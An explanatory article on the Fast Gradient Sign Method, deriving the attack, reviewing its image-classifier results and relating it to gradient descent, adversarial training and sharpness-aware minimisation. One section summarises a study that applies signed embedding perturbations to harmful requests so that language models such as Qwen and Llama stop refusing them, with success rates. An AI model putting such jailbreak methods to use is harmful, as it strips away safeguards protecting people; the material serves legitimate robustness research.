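# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and its relation to gradient descent training

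## Classifiers, loss and gradients

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) alters an input to a machine-learning model, most often an image, so that the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount, using a single gradient calculation to choose each direction. Training a model repeats almost the same calculation many times, so people sometimes describe FGSM as a training step in reverse.

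Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that the method works because neural networks respond nearly linearly to their inputs and those inputs have very many dimensions. Judging this explanation requires knowing how a classifier turns an image into a label and how training sets the classifier's parameters.

### From an image to a loss

A computer stores a grey-scale picture as a grid of brightness values. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture has 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 255. Researchers usually join the rows of the grid into one list of 784 numbers and divide each number by 255, so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so its list has 3,072 entries. The list is the input, x, and its length is the dimension of the input.

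A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a label. It contains adjustable numbers, the weights, which together go by the letter θ. The simplest kind separates two classes, say 3s and 7s. It multiplies each input number by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "7" and a negative score means "3". The margin is the score's distance from zero.

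A neural network stacks several such calculations. *Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, describes a network that turns 3,072 input numbers into 100 intermediate numbers, and those into 10 scores, one for each class. Between the two layers, the network replaces every negative number with zero, an operation called ReLU. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. Even this small network has 308,200 weights, not counting the added constants.

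The score can be any number, so the model converts it to a probability. With two classes it uses the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5, a score of 2 into about 0.88 and a score of −2 into about 0.12. With more classes it uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly the model did on an input x whose correct label is y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training depends on the loss responding to tiny changes in the weights, because the response shows which direction to adjust them. The number of mistakes usually stays the same after such a small change, so it doesn't provide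 this information.

### Gradients and a step of training

A gradient is a list of rates, each giving how fast the loss would change if one number moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. The loss depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a gradient for each. Training uses the weight gradient, ∇θJ, which lists the rate for every weight with the input held fixed. FGSM uses the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which lists the rate for every number in the input with the weights held fixed.

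Backpropagation computes all of these rates with one forward pass through the calculation and one backward pass. Estimating them by slightly changing one weight at a time and recomputing the loss would take 308,200 extra runs for a single gradient of the toy network above. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) demonstrates the method on the function f = (x + y)·z, with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass gives q = x + y = 3 and f = q·z = −12. In the backward pass, f changes with q at the rate z, which is −4, and with z at the rate q, which is 3. Since q rises one for one with x and with y, f changes with each of them at the rate −4 × 1 = −4. As a check, raising x by 0.1 lowers f from −12 to −12.4. A network is a much longer chain of such operations. At each one, the algorithm applies the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the operation's own rate by the rate already computed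 for everything downstream.

Once the weight gradient is known, gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − α∇θJ

The number α is the learning rate, and it sets the length of the step.

For example, a model might have two weights, w = (1, −2), and no added constant. For a "picture" of two pixels, x = (0.8, 0.4), whose correct label is "7", the score is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, the probability of "7" is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. To find the gradient, we work backwards from the loss. The loss changes with the probability at the rate −1/p = −2, and the probability changes with the score at the rate p(1 − p) = 0.25, so the loss changes with the score at the rate −2 × 0.25 = −0.5. The score changes with each weight at a rate equal to the pixel that weight multiplies, so the weight gradient is −0.5 × (0.8, 0.4) = (−0.4, −0.2). With a learning rate of 1, the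 new weights are (1.4, −1.8). The same picture now has a score of 1.12 − 0.72 = 0.4, a probability of about 0.60 and a loss of about 0.51.

Computing the input gradient takes little extra work. The score changes with each pixel at a rate equal to the pixel's weight, so at the original weights the input gradient is −0.5 × (1, −2) = (−0.5, 1). Training adjusts only the weights, so it doesn't use the input gradient. In practice, engineers average the weight gradient over a batch of examples, often between 32 and 256, take one step, and repeat with the next batch.

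### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The perturbation is the list of numbers that the attacker adds to x. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial example" while helping to write an earlier paper led by Szegedy. By 2018 Goodfellow preferred a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. FGSM fits the original, narrower definition, which requires a slight change.

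Two norms are commonly used to measure how slight a perturbation is. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The max norm, also written ℓ∞, is the largest entry, ignoring sign. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 each, about two and a half of the 255 grey levels, the perturbation has a max norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of √(784 × 0.01²) = 28 × 0.01 = 0.28. Brightening only one pixel by 0.28 would give the same Euclidean norm, but a max norm 28 times as large.

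FGSM limits the max norm of the perturbation, so the attacker may change every number in the input at once, but none by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues related this limit to the precision of the data. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not treat two images differently when no pixel differs by more than that.

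A second argument for the max norm concerns labels. A researcher who perturbs a picture wants to be sure that the correct answer stays the same. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits of different classes and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in Euclidean norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel had a larger Euclidean norm, 4.8, but left a 4 recognizable as a 4. In the max norm, the noise measures 0.3 and the differences between the pairs of digits measure at least 0.76, so the changes that alter the label are correctly ranked as larger. This happens because a cap on every pixel prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels to erase one stroke or draw another. Goodfellow still calls the set-up a toy game that is good for basic research but a poor model of most real attacks.

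### What the attacker knows

The input gradient depends on the weights, so an attacker needs them to compute it exactly. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on such attacks, lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the model's input features, the learning algorithm along with its loss, and the trained weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. FGSM doesn't require the training data, because the network's structure, weights and loss are enough to run backpropagation.

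A black-box attacker, at the other extreme, can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) defend the white-box assumption as a test against the worst case, although few real attackers have a company's weights. In both settings the attacker changes only the input, not the weights. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

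### Gradient attacks before December 2014

Fooling a classifier with small changes to its input predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the technique to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Gradient-based attacks followed in 2013, when two groups independently used them against neural networks as well as linear models.

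Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013) applied gradient descent to the input in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their procedure starts from a malicious sample and computes the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. It then takes a short step that lowers the score towards "legitimate". If the sample is now more than a set distance from the original, the procedure moves it back to that limit, and then it repeats the process. On a linear classifier trained with 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, the altered 3s looked only faintly like 7s, but the classifier reliably misclassified them.

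Biggio and colleagues mainly tested the attack on software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the attack could only add them. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack was only slightly weaker when the attacker lacked the weights and used a stand-in model trained on 100 files. Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled at the start. When they added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, many of those attacks succeeded.

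Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set a harder target. They looked for the smallest perturbation r, in Euclidean norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a neural network in general, so they settled for an approximation, which was to minimise

c·|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

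The constant c sets how much weight is given to keeping the perturbation small, relative to fooling the classifier. For each value of c, the method runs a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their allowed range. L-BFGS is an optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. Because the method also has to search over c, a single adversarial example could take many gradient calculations.

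It worked on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, classified them as ostriches. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two grey levels and almost invisible.

The MNIST results are more informative, because Szegedy and colleagues compared the perturbations with random noise. For one network with two hidden layers, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, five times as large, made the same network err on only 5% of images. The perturbations also affected other networks. When the researchers enlarged them to 0.1 and gave the altered digits to a second network, trained on a separate half of the data, it misclassified 43% of them. Noise of that size produced 2.7% errors. Simple linear classifiers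 were vulnerable too, which counts against the idea that depth causes the vulnerability.

Szegedy and colleagues had early signs that training on adversarial examples could improve a network. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that using L-BFGS to produce new examples throughout training took too much computation to be practical at the time.

The larger problem was that nobody knew why the attack worked. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space, and others suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear or had fitted their training data too closely. None of these guesses clearly explained why a network that reads heavily speckled digits correctly should fail on a change one-fifth the size in a deliberately chosen direction.

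## How one signed step changes a prediction

### Deriving the step

Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues turned the problem round. They fixed ε as the attacker's budget and asked which perturbation within it raises the loss the most. If η stands for the perturbation, the attacker wants to

maximise J(θ, x + η, y), with every entry of η between −ε and ε

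For an input of two numbers the allowed perturbations form a square centred on the original, and for longer inputs they form a box.

Since a network's loss is too complicated to maximise exactly, FGSM uses a first-order approximation of it. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the entries of the input gradient. A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly the sum of each rate times the matching change:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

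The first term on the right doesn't depend on η, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Each product in the sum contains just one entry of η, and the cap applies to each entry separately, which means that the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. Where the rate is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the product equals ε times the size of the rate. The sign function, which returns +1, −1 or 0, expresses all these choices at once:

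x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Every entry therefore moves by exactly ε, unless its rate is zero, in which case it doesn't move. The predicted rise in the loss is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe the same step geometrically, as picking the point of the box that has the largest inner product with the input gradient. That point is normally a corner. The box around an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, far too many to try, but FGSM needs only one gradient to choose among them.

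The two-pixel picture from the earlier training step, x = (0.8, 0.4), had an input gradient of (−0.5, 1). With ε = 0.1, the signed step lowers the first pixel and raises the second, giving (0.7, 0.5). The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and it actually rises by 0.16, from 0.69 to 0.85.

The 2014 paper contains two slips that can confuse readers who follow its derivation. Goodfellow and colleagues write that they linearise the loss around the current value of θ, but the weights are fixed and the expansion is around the input x. For linear models, they also set η = sign(w), omitting the ε that appears in the change in score they derive from it. Neither slip affects the formula for the attack.

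The sign function discards the size of each rate because the attack limits the change to each pixel separately. Changing an unimportant pixel by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to an important one, so there is no reason to change any pixel by less than ε. FGSM also takes a full-length step when the whole gradient is tiny, as it often is when a model gives the right answer a probability close to 1. The gradient search of Biggio and colleagues stalled where scores were nearly flat, but a signed step needs only rates that the computer can distinguish from zero. It is less certain whether the signs of such small rates are still a good guide at a distance of ε.

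In practice, the result is usually clipped to the valid pixel range. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so a black pixel that the formula would darken further stays black. After clipping, some entries have moved by less than ε, and this alone can make the real rise in the loss smaller than predicted.

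### A linear model with 100 inputs

Suppose a linear model has 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and each weight is +0.1 or −0.1. The model has no bias term, and it predicts the correct label, +1, when the score is positive. Suppose also that 60 inputs have the same sign as their weights, so each adds 0.1 to the score, and the other 40 have the opposite sign, so each subtracts 0.1. The score is 6 − 4 = 2, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13.

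At this point the loss changes with the score at a rate of −(1 − 0.88) = −0.12. The rate for each input is that number times the input's weight, so every entry of the input gradient has a size of about 0.012 and the opposite sign to its weight. The signed step accordingly moves each input against its weight. With ε = 0.25, the 60 helpful inputs shrink from a size of 1 to 0.75, and the 40 unhelpful ones grow to 1.25. The new score is

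60 × 0.075 − 40 × 0.125 = 4.5 − 5 = −0.5

The probability of the correct label falls to 0.38, and the model now predicts the wrong class. No input has changed sign. The change to each input lowered the score by only 0.025, but the changes to all 100 together lowered it by 2.5. With more inputs of this kind, the total drop would be larger.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.25, each toss raises or lowers the score by 0.025, and most of these changes cancel. The standard deviation of the total is √100 × 0.025 = 0.25, so the score typically ends up between 1.75 and 2.25, and the probability between 0.85 and 0.90. The prediction changes only if at least 91 of the 100 tosses lower the score, which has a chance of less than two in a billion billion. The random perturbation and the signed step have the same max norm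 and the same Euclidean norm, and differ only in direction.

A signed step brings the score down to zero at ε = 0.2. Random changes would have to be ten times as large, 2 per input, before they typically moved the score that far, and they would be as likely to raise it as to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with an average of zero has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed list of numbers, including a gradient, and that in many cases it reduces the loss. If a neural network behaves at all like this linear model, it should withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller change in a chosen direction, as the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues did.

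The example also shows a limit of the first-order approximation. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97, an increase of 0.85, but the formula gives an increase of only 0.25 × 100 × 0.012 = 0.30. The formula uses the initial rate of change, 0.12 per unit of score, for the whole step. The loss curve gets steeper as the score falls, and the rate reaches 0.62 at a score of −0.5.

The signed step still has exactly the right direction, because the loss always rises when the score falls, and no perturbation in the box lowers a linear score more. For logistic regression, which is a linear model with a sigmoid, FGSM therefore finds the input with the highest loss in the box, however large ε is. This is not guaranteed for a neural network, because its score can be nonlinear within the box. Later multi-step attacks therefore recompute the gradient at each step.

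### The attacks reported in 2014

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GoogLeNet, a deep network built at Google. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then added a signed step with ε = 0.007, and the model labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, this ε corresponds to one grey level, the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. The sign pattern alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence, so the step didn't work by adding a pattern that the model already classified as a gibbon.

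For smaller images Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates over whole test sets:

| Images | Model | ε | Error rate after the step | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, ten digits | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, 3s against 7s | logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

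The shallow softmax classifier here computes ten linear scores, one for each digit. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

The logistic regression result matters most for the theory because the attack involves no approximation there. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered test images. Its gradient has the same signs for every 7 and the opposite signs for every 3, so adding a single pattern of ±0.25 to one digit and subtracting it from the other made the model misclassify almost every image. The pattern takes its signs from the model's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person looking at it wouldn't recognise any connection with 3s and 7s.

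The budgets in the table are on different scales. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of a pixel's full range. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a step of 0.1 is about a fifth of that standard deviation. Both changes are larger than the one made to the panda image.

The panda is a single image, so it doesn't show how often the attack works on large photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by attacking Inception v3, a later Google network that classified 78.4% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. With pixel changes of 2 to 32 grey levels out of 255, FGSM produced an error rate of 63% to 69%, so the network still classified about a third of the pictures correctly.

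In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), the same three researchers ran the attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The smallest budget, 2 grey levels, halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same up to a budget of 32 and fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, when people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The researchers stress that FGSM doesn't guarantee a misclassification. They also printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the network, although they hadn't designed the perturbations to survive printing.

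### Is a change of 0.25 small?

The argument from the precision of image files applies to the panda but not to the MNIST results, where the step of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. In a footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that MNIST digits are essentially binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink, so a classifier should be able to tolerate values that vary within a range 0.5 wide. They added that people have no difficulty reading the altered images.

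Inkawhich repeated the attack on a small convolutional network with a range of budgets. The network classified 98.7% of unaltered digits correctly, but its accuracy fell as the budget ε grew, to 96.3% at ε = 0.05, 90.6% at 0.1, 77.9% at 0.15, 55.8% at 0.2, 32.5% at 0.25 and 16.5% at 0.3. Inkawhich found that the perturbations start to become visible at about 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, though people can still read the digits. FGSM was therefore a fairly weak attack on this network at budgets too small for people to notice, and most of the loss in accuracy came at budgets where the changes were visible.

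Visible noise doesn't weaken the argument as long as the correct label stays the same. A signed step of 0.25 computed from a model's gradient seems to leave the label unchanged, but some other perturbations of similar size change it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) designed perturbations to change the label people would give an image, rather than the label a model would give. For each of 100 digits, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to build a perturbation within the budget ε. A perturbation succeeded if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, the automated procedure succeeded on 21% of digits and changes made by hand succeeded on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

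This weakens the reassurance Goodfellow drew from the large max-norm distances between MNIST digits. A perturbation can make people stop calling an image a 3 without turning it into another image from the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network proven to keep its prediction on 87% of test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On their hand-made images within that limit, its predictions matched the human labels only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answer after the correct label had changed.

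A budget of 0.25 was not tested, so the share of digits that someone could relabel at that budget is unknown. The 2014 error rates still measure genuine errors, because people could read the altered digits. But 0.25 is not small in the way the panda's perturbation is, and it would be a mistake to require a model to give the same answer throughout a box of that size around every digit.

### Targeted and Euclidean versions

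Standard FGSM pushes the input away from the correct label without regard to where it ends up. On ImageNet, which has many similar classes, the result can be a dull mistake such as one breed of sled dog for another. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t computes the loss for that label and steps downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted form of the method as one step of gradient descent on the loss of the target label. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same perturbation, because lowering one label's probability raises the other's. With more classes, the two perturbations can differ.

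Kurakin and colleagues used either a random class or the class to which the network gave the lowest probability as the target. Targeting the lowest-probability class reduced the accuracy of their normally trained network from 78.4% to 30.8% at a budget of 2 grey levels and to 27.2% at 4. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, so these figures don't show how often the network predicted the target class.

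Another variant changes the budget instead of the goal. If the attacker limits the Euclidean norm of the perturbation to δ, the cap no longer applies to each pixel separately, and it pays to spend more on the pixels that matter more. The first-order approximation is then largest when the perturbation is proportional to the gradient:

x′ = x + δ · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the Euclidean norm, and the predicted rise in the loss is δ times this norm of the gradient. In the two-pixel picture, the signed step with ε = 0.1 has a Euclidean norm of 0.141 and lowers the score by 0.30. A Euclidean step of the same length changes the pixels by −0.063 and +0.126, in proportion to the weights. It lowers the score slightly more, by 0.32, but exceeds the limit of 0.1 on the second pixel. In the 100-input example, the two steps are the same because all the weights have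 the same size.

Sources name these versions differently. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) calls the Euclidean version the "fast gradient method", or FGM, because it involves no sign function. The manual of a widely used software library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), calls all the versions FGSM for simplicity. Results labelled FGSM are therefore comparable only if the papers reporting them state the norm. Goodfellow and colleagues also report that rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples.

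### The cost of a step, and skipping the backward pass

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass. Taking signs, multiplying by ε and adding the result to the image require almost no extra computation. A further forward pass shows whether the prediction has changed. An attacker can try several values of ε with the same gradient, because the direction of the step doesn't depend on ε.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports how much faster FGSM is than the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, FGSM took 20 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the optimisation method took more than 4 seconds. On one CIFAR-10 network, the times were 180 milliseconds and more than 50 seconds. This difference made it feasible to generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

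FGSM gives up precision for speed. DeepFool, proposed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and moves the input the shortest Euclidean distance to the point where the predicted class would change. It took 110 milliseconds on the same MNIST network and found perturbations with about a fifth of the Euclidean norm of FGSM's. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FGSM, which spreads its change over every pixel because it limits the max norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one FGSM perturbation size per dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so many images received a larger change than they needed. But they also found that on some datasets, no perturbation size made FGSM succeed on every image.

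For very large models, even one backward pass per example takes a lot of computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass by estimating the input gradient from the forward pass. The paper studies language models, which convert each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack adds a signed step to the embeddings of a harmful request that the model normally refuses, to try to make the model comply.

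Ciosek and colleagues first compute exact gradients for a set of training prompts and record the numbers in one of the model's middle layers. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the gradient from those numbers. To attack a new prompt, they run the model only as far as that layer, multiply the numbers there by the fitted coefficients and take the sign of the result. FGSM tolerates a rough prediction better than most uses of a gradient because it uses only the sign of each entry. They also prove that the best possible prediction is linear in an idealised, infinitely wide network, though they don't claim that this holds for real language models.

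On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the method raised the number of perturbations per second for the model Qwen3-4B from 5.1 to 60.5. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successful attacks per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%. For Llama-2-7B, the success rate fell less, from 18.6% to 15.4%, and successful attacks per second rose from 1.37 to 7.28.

These rates exclude the time spent on fitting. Ciosek and colleagues calculated how many examples it takes to make up for that time in only one configuration, a Euclidean attack on Qwen2.5-3B, where the method became faster overall after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked examples. A different model or kind of prompt may require a new fit. The predictions were also less reliable on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, where the signed step succeeded on 4% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 22% for exact gradients.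 The method therefore suits someone who needs many adversarial examples from one model and can discard most of them. An attacker with a single prompt would do better to run the backward pass. Both approaches require direct access to the embeddings, because these perturbations can't be entered as text.

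## Why the method is called a training step in reverse

### The two updates side by side

Gradient descent and FGSM both start from the gradient of the same loss, J(θ, x, y):

training: θ ← θ − α∇θJ(θ, x, y)

FGSM: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

FGSM is called a training step in reverse because it keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed picture.

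Teachers often introduce the attack this way, as Inkawhich does in the PyTorch tutorial. In *Adversarial Examples*, a set of slides for a Northwestern University course, Pardo (2020) describes gradient descent as moving the decision boundary, the line between one predicted class and another, and then asks what would happen if we moved a data point instead. The next slides show the pseudocode for gradient descent and then, under the heading "Just flip which thing we're optimizing", the same pseudocode with the input replacing the weights and a plus sign replacing the minus.

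The word "reverse" is accurate in that the attack raises the loss instead of lowering it, and changes the input instead of the weights. It is misleading if it suggests that the attack undoes training. The weights don't change, so the model still gives the original picture, and every other picture, the same label as before. Only the altered copy gets a different label. We can't tell from comparing the two formulas whether gradient descent makes models vulnerable in the first place.

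The 100-input model shows the difference in numbers. Its score was 2, and the loss changed with the score at a rate of −0.119. Each entry of the weight gradient is that rate times an input of +1 or −1, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves every weight by 0.0119. The 60 helpful weights grow from 0.1 to 0.1119 in size, and the 40 unhelpful ones shrink to 0.0881. The new score is

60 × 0.1119 − 40 × 0.0881 = 3.19

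The training step therefore raises the score by about 1.19 and reduces the loss from 0.13 to 0.04. The signed step with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by 2.5 and leaves all 100 weights unchanged.

Undoing the training step would require moving each weight back by 0.0119. A step of gradient ascent on the weights at the same learning rate would move them less than this, because the loss is flatter at the new score. It would only lower the score from 3.19 to 2.80.

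### One backward pass gives both gradients

The two gradients share nearly all of their calculation. Suppose the first layer of a network computes z = Wx, where W is a grid of weights with one row for each entry of z and one column for each input number. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back to z, where it produces the list δ = ∂J/∂z, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of z. (This δ has nothing to do with the Euclidean limit in the previous section.) The last step is then different for the two gradients:

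weight gradient = δxᵀ, with the entry δᵢxⱼ in row i and column j

input gradient = Wᵀδ, with the entry W₁ⱼδ₁ + W₂ⱼδ₂ + … for input number j

The weight in row i and column j affects only zᵢ, at the rate xⱼ, so its gradient is a single product. The gradient for pixel xⱼ is a sum over column j of the weight matrix, because the pixel affects every entry of z.

For example, let x = (0.8, 0.4), let the rows of W be (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), and let δ = (−0.5, 0.2). The weight gradient has the rows (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.16, 0.08). The input gradient is (−0.5 + 0.1, 1 + 0.2) = (−0.4, 1.2). The calculation for the earlier two-pixel model is the same but uses only the first row of W.

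The weight gradient is thus computed from the picture, and the input gradient from the weights. The difference matters for black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST digit. If xⱼ is 0, the weights in column j have zero gradient, so a training step on that picture doesn't change them. The input gradient for the same pixel is usually not zero, so a signed step can brighten the pixel, which lets those weights affect the output.

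Software often computes both the input gradient and the weight gradient, then discards one. Inkawhich's code marks the image as requiring a gradient, runs the ordinary backward pass, and reads the input gradient. The same pass also computes the weight gradient, but the code has no optimiser to apply it.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the current model's loss. With a seven-step attack, each weight update normally takes seven forward and backward passes for the perturbation and one for the weights. The paper's method computes the gradients for both in a single forward and backward pass, then updates the weights to lower the loss and takes a signed step on the perturbation to raise it. It repeats this several times on the same batch so that the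 perturbation can build up, and trains for fewer epochs to compensate.

On CIFAR-10, training with eight repeats per batch took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for the seven-step version. The drawback of the shared pass is that each signed step is computed from weights that the training step has just replaced. Researchers still use the shortcut, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

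*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang et al., 2019) saves time in another way. The formula Wᵀδ contains only the first layer's weights, and the rest of the network affects the result only through δ. The method runs one full forward and backward pass, then updates the perturbation several times, doing most of the calculation in the first layer.

### Harder cases

Whether an update lowers or raises the loss is not enough to distinguish training from an attack. The table shows several updates to the 100-input example, where the score starts at 2. Updates to the weights use a learning rate of 0.1, and updates to the input use signed steps with ε = 0.25.

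| Update | What changes | Which label's loss | Direction of the loss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | weights | correct | down | 3.19 |
| Gradient ascent on the weights | weights | correct | up | 0.81 |
| FGSM | input | correct | up | −0.5 |
| Targeted FGSM | input | attacker's choice | down | −0.5 |
| Signed descent on the input | input | correct | down | 4.5 |

Targeted FGSM has the same minus sign as training, but it is still an attack. Kurakin and colleagues repeated small steps of this kind towards the least likely label, and the network misclassified more than 99% of the resulting pictures. If the same formula uses the correct label instead, the input becomes easier to classify. Whether an update is an attack therefore depends on both the sign in front of the gradient and the label used in the loss.

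Of the updates in the table, gradient ascent on the weights comes closest to running training backwards. It raises the loss, as FGSM does, but it also damages the model. If a second input agrees with the original in 80 of its 100 entries, the weight step lowers that input's score too, by 0.72. FGSM does not change the second input's score.

A training method can also raise the loss on purpose. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, SAM. It computes the weight gradient on a batch and moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss. It computes a second gradient there, returns to the original weights, and uses the second gradient for an ordinary step down. The aim is to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, because such models tend to do better on new data.

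If the max norm limits the upward step, the change is ρ · sign(∇θJ), which is the FGSM formula with weights in place of pixels. In the 100-input example, moving every weight by 0.025 lowers the score by 2.5, as much as moving every input by 0.25. A tenth of the change is enough for the weights because they are a tenth the size of the inputs.

Foret and colleagues compared this signed version with a Euclidean one on a CIFAR-10 network. The Euclidean version gave better test accuracy, and both did better than random changes to the weights. In their main experiments, SAM reduced one network's CIFAR-10 test error from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though the ordinary runs trained for twice as many passes through the data to make up for SAM's second backward pass. They also tried up to five upward steps instead of one. More steps found a larger rise in the training error, but the test error stayed between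 2.73% and 2.77%. One rough step was therefore enough here, although it can badly understate the worst case.

Researchers also apply SAM to language models. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model with about a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and trained it on a further 50 billion using SAM. After they trained it on mathematics problems, it had lost 31% less of its earlier ability than a model trained with a standard optimiser during the 50-billion-token stage. The idea is that later training changes the weights, so a model that tolerates small changes to them should forget less.

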